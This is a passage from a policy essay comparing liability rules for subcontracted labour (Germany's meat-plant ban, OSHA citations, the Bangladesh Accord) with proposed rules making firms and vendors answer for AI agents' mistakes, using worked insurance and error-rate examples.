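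A record is also less reliable if the company that keeps it can change it, as Fujitsu could change branch accounts. If the agents come from two companies, each company could keep a digitally signed copy of every message, so that neither could later alter an address unnoticed. The copies don't help if both companies delete them after 30 days and the hotel only learns in the third month why its guests never came.

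Keeping all the logs for years would put travelers' privacy at risk, because the logs would contain names, payment details and medical excuses. A firm could limit the risk by deleting routine records after a set period and keeping those connected to a complaint. But the hotel can't complain before the records are deleted unless someone tells it why the bookings disappeared, and it has no contract that entitles it to either company's logs. Without a legal right to see them, it might have to sue to find out who was responsible, and that could easily cost more than the $20,000 it lost.

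## Rules that return losses to those who control the work

Governments and large buyers have tried several ways to hold lead firms responsible for work they contract out. Most of these have a rough counterpart for AI agents, although the older rules mainly protect workers and the AI versions would mainly protect customers.

| Tried for contracted work | Possible rule for AI agents |
|---|---|
| Germany's ban on subcontracting in meat plants | Full liability of the deploying firm when an agent does an employee's job |
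| Safety citations against several employers, and joint-employer rules | Joint and several liability of the deploying firm and the vendor |
| Lead-firm liability for subcontractors' unpaid wages | Compulsory insurance or bonds |
| Electronic records of working hours | Duties to keep and disclose logs |
| The Bangladesh factory safety accord | A right to human reconsideration |

### Germany's ban on subcontracting in meat plants

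German meat companies used to rely heavily on subcontractors, which often recruited workers in Eastern Europe. Since January 2021, a law has required the companies to employ their own staff for slaughtering, cutting and processing. It exempts butchers with fewer than 50 workers, and until April 2024 it allowed some temporary staff in processing. Germany's constitutional court has upheld the ban on subcontracted slaughtering (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2026).

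The companies hired nearly all of the subcontractors' workers. In *Die Evaluation nach § 8 des Gesetzes zur Sicherung von Arbeitnehmerrechten*, an evaluation for the German labor ministry, Sommer, Karb and colleagues (2024) found that subcontractors' share of the industry's workforce fell from about 21% in 2019 to 5% in 2021. The overall injury rate hardly changed, but injuries shifted from the subcontractors to the companies.

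| Injuries per 1,000 full-time workers | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industry | 53.8 | 53.2 | 53.0 |
| Industrial meat companies | 54.2 | 57.2 | 62.9 |
| Subcontractors and similar service companies | 60.7 | 59.5 | 42.2 |

The meat companies' rate probably rose because they took over the dangerous jobs. A firm that became fully liable for its AI agent would likewise report higher losses even if the agent made no more mistakes than before.

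These figures end after the law's first year. Some subcontractors had failed to report injuries, so the real improvement may be larger than the table suggests. Interviews with managers show that the ban changed their incentives. One recalled that when a subcontractor's worker cut a finger, somebody else turned up the next morning. Now, the manager said, "the employee who is sick costs us money." Companies began supplying better knives and protective clothing and studying the causes of accidents. Inspectors in North Rhine-Westphalia found fewer safety defects per visit, though they attributed some of the decline to more frequent inspections.

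The closest AI rule would make a deploying firm pay for an agent's mistakes whenever the agent does a job that an employee did or would have done. The travel company then could not reduce its liability by moving a decision from a clerk to software. But the rule would not help the many customers who never file a claim.

Firms may also find ways around such a rule. Some meat companies shed responsibility for their workers' poor housing by turning it into private rentals. Sommer and colleagues think that if the law had banned only subcontracting, subcontractors might have carried on as temp agencies. A travel company could escape a rule about its own AI agents by hiring a call center that uses them. The rule would therefore have to cover agents that contractors run on the firm's behalf.

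### Making more than one company answer

The US safety agency OSHA can cite several employers for the same hazard. Its directive covers companies that created the hazard, exposed their own workers to it, were responsible for correcting it, or controlled the site. Inspectors first identify which of these roles each company had, then decide whether to cite it. The policy applies in every industry, according to Boise State University's *Multi-Employer Citation Policy*.

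Joint-employer rules go further and treat two companies as employers of the same workers, but joint employment is harder to prove. Rabinowitz's *Missed Opportunities* explains that OSHA, by contrast, can cite a lead firm for a hazard without showing that the firm controlled wages, benefits or other terms of employment. Agencies and courts also disagree about how much control makes a company a joint employer. In 2015 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces US law on unions, decided that indirect control could count, but it has since rewritten its test more than once.

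OSHA has used its policy mostly in construction. Rabinowitz blames this partly on government lawyers' overcautious reading of a 1998 appeals court decision, which held that a company doesn't control a subcontractor's safety merely because it can end the contract. The decision gives lead firms some reason to minimize their involvement.

No published evaluation of the multi-employer policy seems to exist. CLEAR's *Research Synthesis* (2014), a review for the US Department of Labor, assessed 27 studies of OSHA enforcement in general, but those studies can't show what citing a second employer adds. The main argument for the policy is that it reaches more workplaces. Rabinowitz points out that one citation against a franchisor could get a hazard fixed at thousands of locations. David Weil, interviewed in Childress's *How Subcontracting Affects Worker Safety* (2012), compares pursuing small subcontractors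 one at a time to playing Whac-a-Mole.

OSHA's categories fit AI agents fairly well. If an update makes the refund agent misread dates, the vendor created the problem and the travel company exposes its customers to it. Either company may be able to correct it. A regulator could penalize each one for what it failed to do, but the fines would go to the government.

Joint and several liability would protect the traveler if either the vendor or the travel company went bankrupt, but not if both did. It also wouldn't stop the vendor from passing the loss back to the travel company through an indemnity clause, unless the law voided such clauses, as Colorado's law will for discrimination.

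### Insurance and the price of care

Some rules make a lead firm guarantee a smaller company's debts. In California, for example, a general contractor on a private building project usually has to pay the workers if a subcontractor doesn't. Germany adopted a related rule in 2017 that made meat companies liable for social insurance contributions their subcontractors failed to pay. Sommer and colleagues report that the 2017 law as a whole improved conditions only slightly. One likely reason is that inspectors could rarely prove how many hours people had worked, which made it hard to show what was owed under the guarantee.

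Compulsory insurance would similarly have a solvent company pay for harm caused by a small AI vendor. Suppose a vendor, like the contractor in the earlier judgment-proof example, has $50,000 in assets and a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 million of harm. A $4,000 safety test would halve that chance. The vendor is liable whenever harm occurs, and the law now requires it to insure the full $1 million. The table assumes that premiums equal the insurer's expected payments.

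| | Vendor's yearly cost without the test | Vendor's yearly cost with the test | Does it buy the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $500 | $4,250 | No |
| Full insurance, cheaper for vendors that test | $10,000 | $9,000 | Yes |
| Full insurance, same premium for everyone | $10,000 | $14,000 | No |
| Same premium for everyone, vendor pays the first $50,000 of a loss | $10,000 | $13,750 | No |

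Any of the three policies would guarantee injured people full payment, but the vendor buys the test only if its premium depends on testing. When everyone pays the same premium, the insurer keeps the full $5,000 that the test saves.

Making the vendor pay the first part of each loss barely helps, because the vendor can't afford to cover enough of the loss to make the test worth buying.

An insurer therefore has to find out which vendors test. If it gave the lower premium to every vendor that says it tests and charged the full $10,000 to those it caught lying, it would have to catch at least 80% of the liars to make testing the cheaper choice. It would learn little by waiting for claims, since a vendor that never tests has an 82% chance of going 20 years without a loss, compared with 90% for one that always tests.

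A flat premium is still useful because it builds the average cost of harm into the agent's price, but it gives vendors no reason to do better than average.

With a bond, the vendor sets aside its own money for injured people to claim, which gives it good reason to test its product. But a vendor with $50,000 can't set aside $1 million. If another company posts the bond for a fee, that company has to check how careful the vendor is, just as an insurer would.

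Compulsory insurance also works only if insurers are willing to sell it, and some are now excluding AI from their policies. A fault in a widely used model could produce claims against many vendors in the same year, the kind of risk insurers find hardest to cover. Lawmakers might have to cap the required coverage, and customers would bear losses above the cap.

US workers' compensation insurance generally protects employers from injury lawsuits, so some companies that use temps or franchisees want to count as employers. Rabinowitz cites a Massachusetts case in which a company got this protection because a staffing agency's policy also covered it, and argues that a company with that protection should also have a duty to prevent injuries. The same condition would make sense for any AI insurance scheme that limited lawsuits.

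### Records that prove what happened

The German meat law also requires electronic, tamper-proof records of working hours. Illegally long hours had been common, partly because inspectors could hardly ever prove them. The new records largely ended the practice and let inspectors reliably prove minimum-wage violations for the first time. Sommer and colleagues concluded that these violations had become rarer, even though the official count was rising.

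A duty to keep logs of AI agents' decisions would probably also increase the number of known mistakes at first, and critics might wrongly conclude that the agents were getting worse.

Records help most when someone with a reason to look for violations can read them. *Neue Arbeitswelt in der Fleischindustrie* (Erol and Schulten, 2025), a study for a union-linked foundation, found that works councils, which employees elect to represent them, could now check everyone's hours. But it covered only companies with works councils, so the records may have helped less elsewhere.

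The refund desk's customers have no works council, but an outside auditor could check a sample of refusals for them, and each customer could have a right to the log of their own case. Kolt describes proposals that go further, including monitoring agents in real time and giving auditors access to the underlying models' code and training data. A court could also presume the agent was wrong if the firm deleted the log too early, much as European product law penalizes companies that withhold evidence.

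Such duties would help customers prove their claims, and help insurers and courts work out who had been careless. But keeping a log doesn't compensate anyone for a loss, and a traveler who never suspects a mistake won't ask to see it.

Lawmakers could partly address that problem by requiring a firm that confirms one wrong decision to search its logs for others with the same cause. In the earlier missed-connections example, the company would have to compensate all 4,000 customers, including those who never claimed, once it confirmed the first mistake. But this would give the company a strong reason not to confirm that mistake, so someone outside the company would need the power to do so.

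### Fixing problems without a lawsuit

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,000 people, many of whom made clothes for foreign brands that did not employ them. Afterwards, 220 brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a binding agreement to inspect and repair their suppliers' factories, according to Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved*. Other buyers formed a separate program, the Alliance. *Binding Power* (Anner 2018) attributes most of a dramatic improvement in building safety to the Accord.

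The wider effects were mixed. Bossavie, Cho and Heath, writing for VoxEU, compared garment workers with workers in similar industries and estimate that working conditions improved by 0.45 standard deviations after the collapse, a moderate gain. By 2016, however, women's wages had fallen by 25%, and women were 19 percentage points less likely to have a written contract. These estimates reflect the combined effect of all the reforms of the period, including a higher minimum wage.

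*Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* estimates that the response to the disaster left Bangladesh with 33.3% fewer garment factories by 2016 and 28.3% fewer garment jobs by 2017. The disaster itself may have driven some buyers away, and that effect is hard to separate from the effect of the safety agreements. *The Impact of Accord & Alliance Compliance Measures on RMG Firm Performance* (Hossain, Iqbal and Chowdhury, 2025) surveyed 322 companies and found that those in the two programs became more productive, with no significant effect on profits. Both results could be true if the survey left out factories that had already closed.

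An experiment gives clearer evidence of what buyers can achieve. For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024), Boudreau worked with 29 clothing companies that made their suppliers follow a Bangladeshi law requiring safety committees of workers and managers. Boudreau's 2020 summary covers 84 factories, 41 of them chosen at random for enforcement. Compliance and safety improved at those 41 without a significant loss of efficiency, but the badly managed ones did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs.

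A right to human reconsideration would also correct problems without a lawsuit. The traveler could ask for a person to review the agent's refusal, and that person could overrule it. This would help most with losses too small to sue over. Suppose 600 of the 2,000 customers harmed each year ask for a review. Reviewers would correct 540 of the mistakes if they had enough time and caught 90% of them, but only 186 if they skimmed and caught 31%. This right, like the safety committees, therefore depends on good management.

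Even the better reviewers would leave 1,460 mistakes uncorrected. A review may also fail to cover the customer's other costs, so it works better alongside liability than instead of it.

### Small firms and hands-off firms

All these rules cost money, and they would burden small firms most. Suppose testing, logs and insurance cost $20,000 a year regardless of a company's size. A company that makes 200,000 decisions a year pays 10 cents for each, while one that makes 2,000 pays $10. The smaller company may give up an agent that was serving its customers well. The estimated job losses in Bangladesh suggest that safety requirements can shrink an industry, though their exact effect is uncertain.

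It would be best for vendors to bear the fixed costs where possible. A vendor could build the logging system once, spread the $20,000 over 200 firms at $100 each, and arrange insurance for them. Some small firms would still stop using agents. That is a good result if an agent is profitable only because customers bear the losses from its mistakes, but some useful agents would probably disappear too.

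Lawmakers could also exempt small firms. According to the German evaluation, the exemption for butchers was reasonable, mainly because they had hardly used subcontractors anyway, but it was probably unnecessary. Basing an exemption for AI on the number of employees would work badly, since a company with five people can run an agent that makes 200,000 decisions a year. A limit based on the number of decisions, or on how much money the agent can move, would be harder to exploit.

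Liability can also discourage firms from supervising the work they hand over. Rebitzer found this at petrochemical plants, and the German meat industry had a similar problem before the ban. An accident-prevention specialist told the evaluators that some meat companies had closely directed their subcontractors' safety work, which the customs authorities saw as a legal problem. The authorities presumably took it as a sign that the workers were really the meat company's own. Kolt quotes a warning that operators of AI agents could likewise escape liability by failing to control them.

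Kolt would instead ask which company could have prevented the harm and which has the resources to repair it. This is a better test, but firms could try to manipulate it too. A travel company that never asks for the vendor's test results can later say it could not have known about the fault. Courts should therefore consider both what the company knew and what it could have found out with reasonable effort. A thinly funded vendor could likewise point to its lack of resources, which is another reason to require insurance.

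The simplest solution is to make the travel company liable to customers because it gave the job to an agent, however closely it supervised the work. Supervision could then reduce its losses but not increase them. The test of who could have prevented the harm would still matter when the travel company tried to recover money from the vendor.

### Equal or stricter treatment of AI errors

A rule that is too strict could keep firms from using agents that make fewer mistakes than people. Suppose the clerks at the refund desk get 1% of decisions wrong, and the company could instead use an agent that gets 0.7% wrong or one that gets 1.5% wrong. The table shows how much of the loss the company would bear under four rules, leaving out wages and other running costs.

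| Share of losses the company bears | Clerks | Better agent | Worse agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for clerks, 25% for agents | $360,000 | $105,000 | $225,000 |
| 60% for both | $360,000 | $252,000 | $540,000 |
| 60% for clerks, 100% for agents | $360,000 | $420,000 | $900,000 |
| 100% for both | $600,000 | $420,000 | $900,000 |
| *Total losses, whoever bears them* | *$600,000* | *$420,000* | *$900,000* |

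The rule in the first row gives the company reason to choose even the worse agent, while the rule in the third gives it reason to reject even the better one, which would prevent $180,000 of losses. Only the two equal rules give it reason to choose the better agent and reject the worse one. Of those two, the rule that makes the company pay for all losses gives it more reason to prevent mistakes.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two law professors whom Kolt quotes, argue that using an AI agent in place of a person should not reduce anyone's duty of care.

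However, the same legal test may produce unequal results for clerks and AI agents, because an agent's mistakes are harder to prove and the resulting losses can add up to more than a small vendor can pay.

These differences justify stricter rules on logs, evidence and insurance for AI agents. They are a weaker reason to make companies pay more for an agent's mistake than for the same mistake by a clerk, because the customer's loss is the same.

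Higher standards for AI can also move work to riskier suppliers. Agency law requires more care from people with special skills. Kolt warns that if the law treated AI agents the same way, it would hold an agent designed to handle refunds to a higher standard than a general-purpose one doing the same job. Large developers such as OpenAI and Google might then avoid making specialized agents and leave them to companies with less money, whose agents could be less safe.

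The rules for contractors and AI agents also have to be consistent. A manager in the German meat industry responded to the ban on temporary staff by speeding up automation, and later dismissed some former temps and some permanent staff. If the law made lead firms pay for their contractors' mistakes but not for their software's, more of them would have a reason to automate, even where the software made more mistakes.
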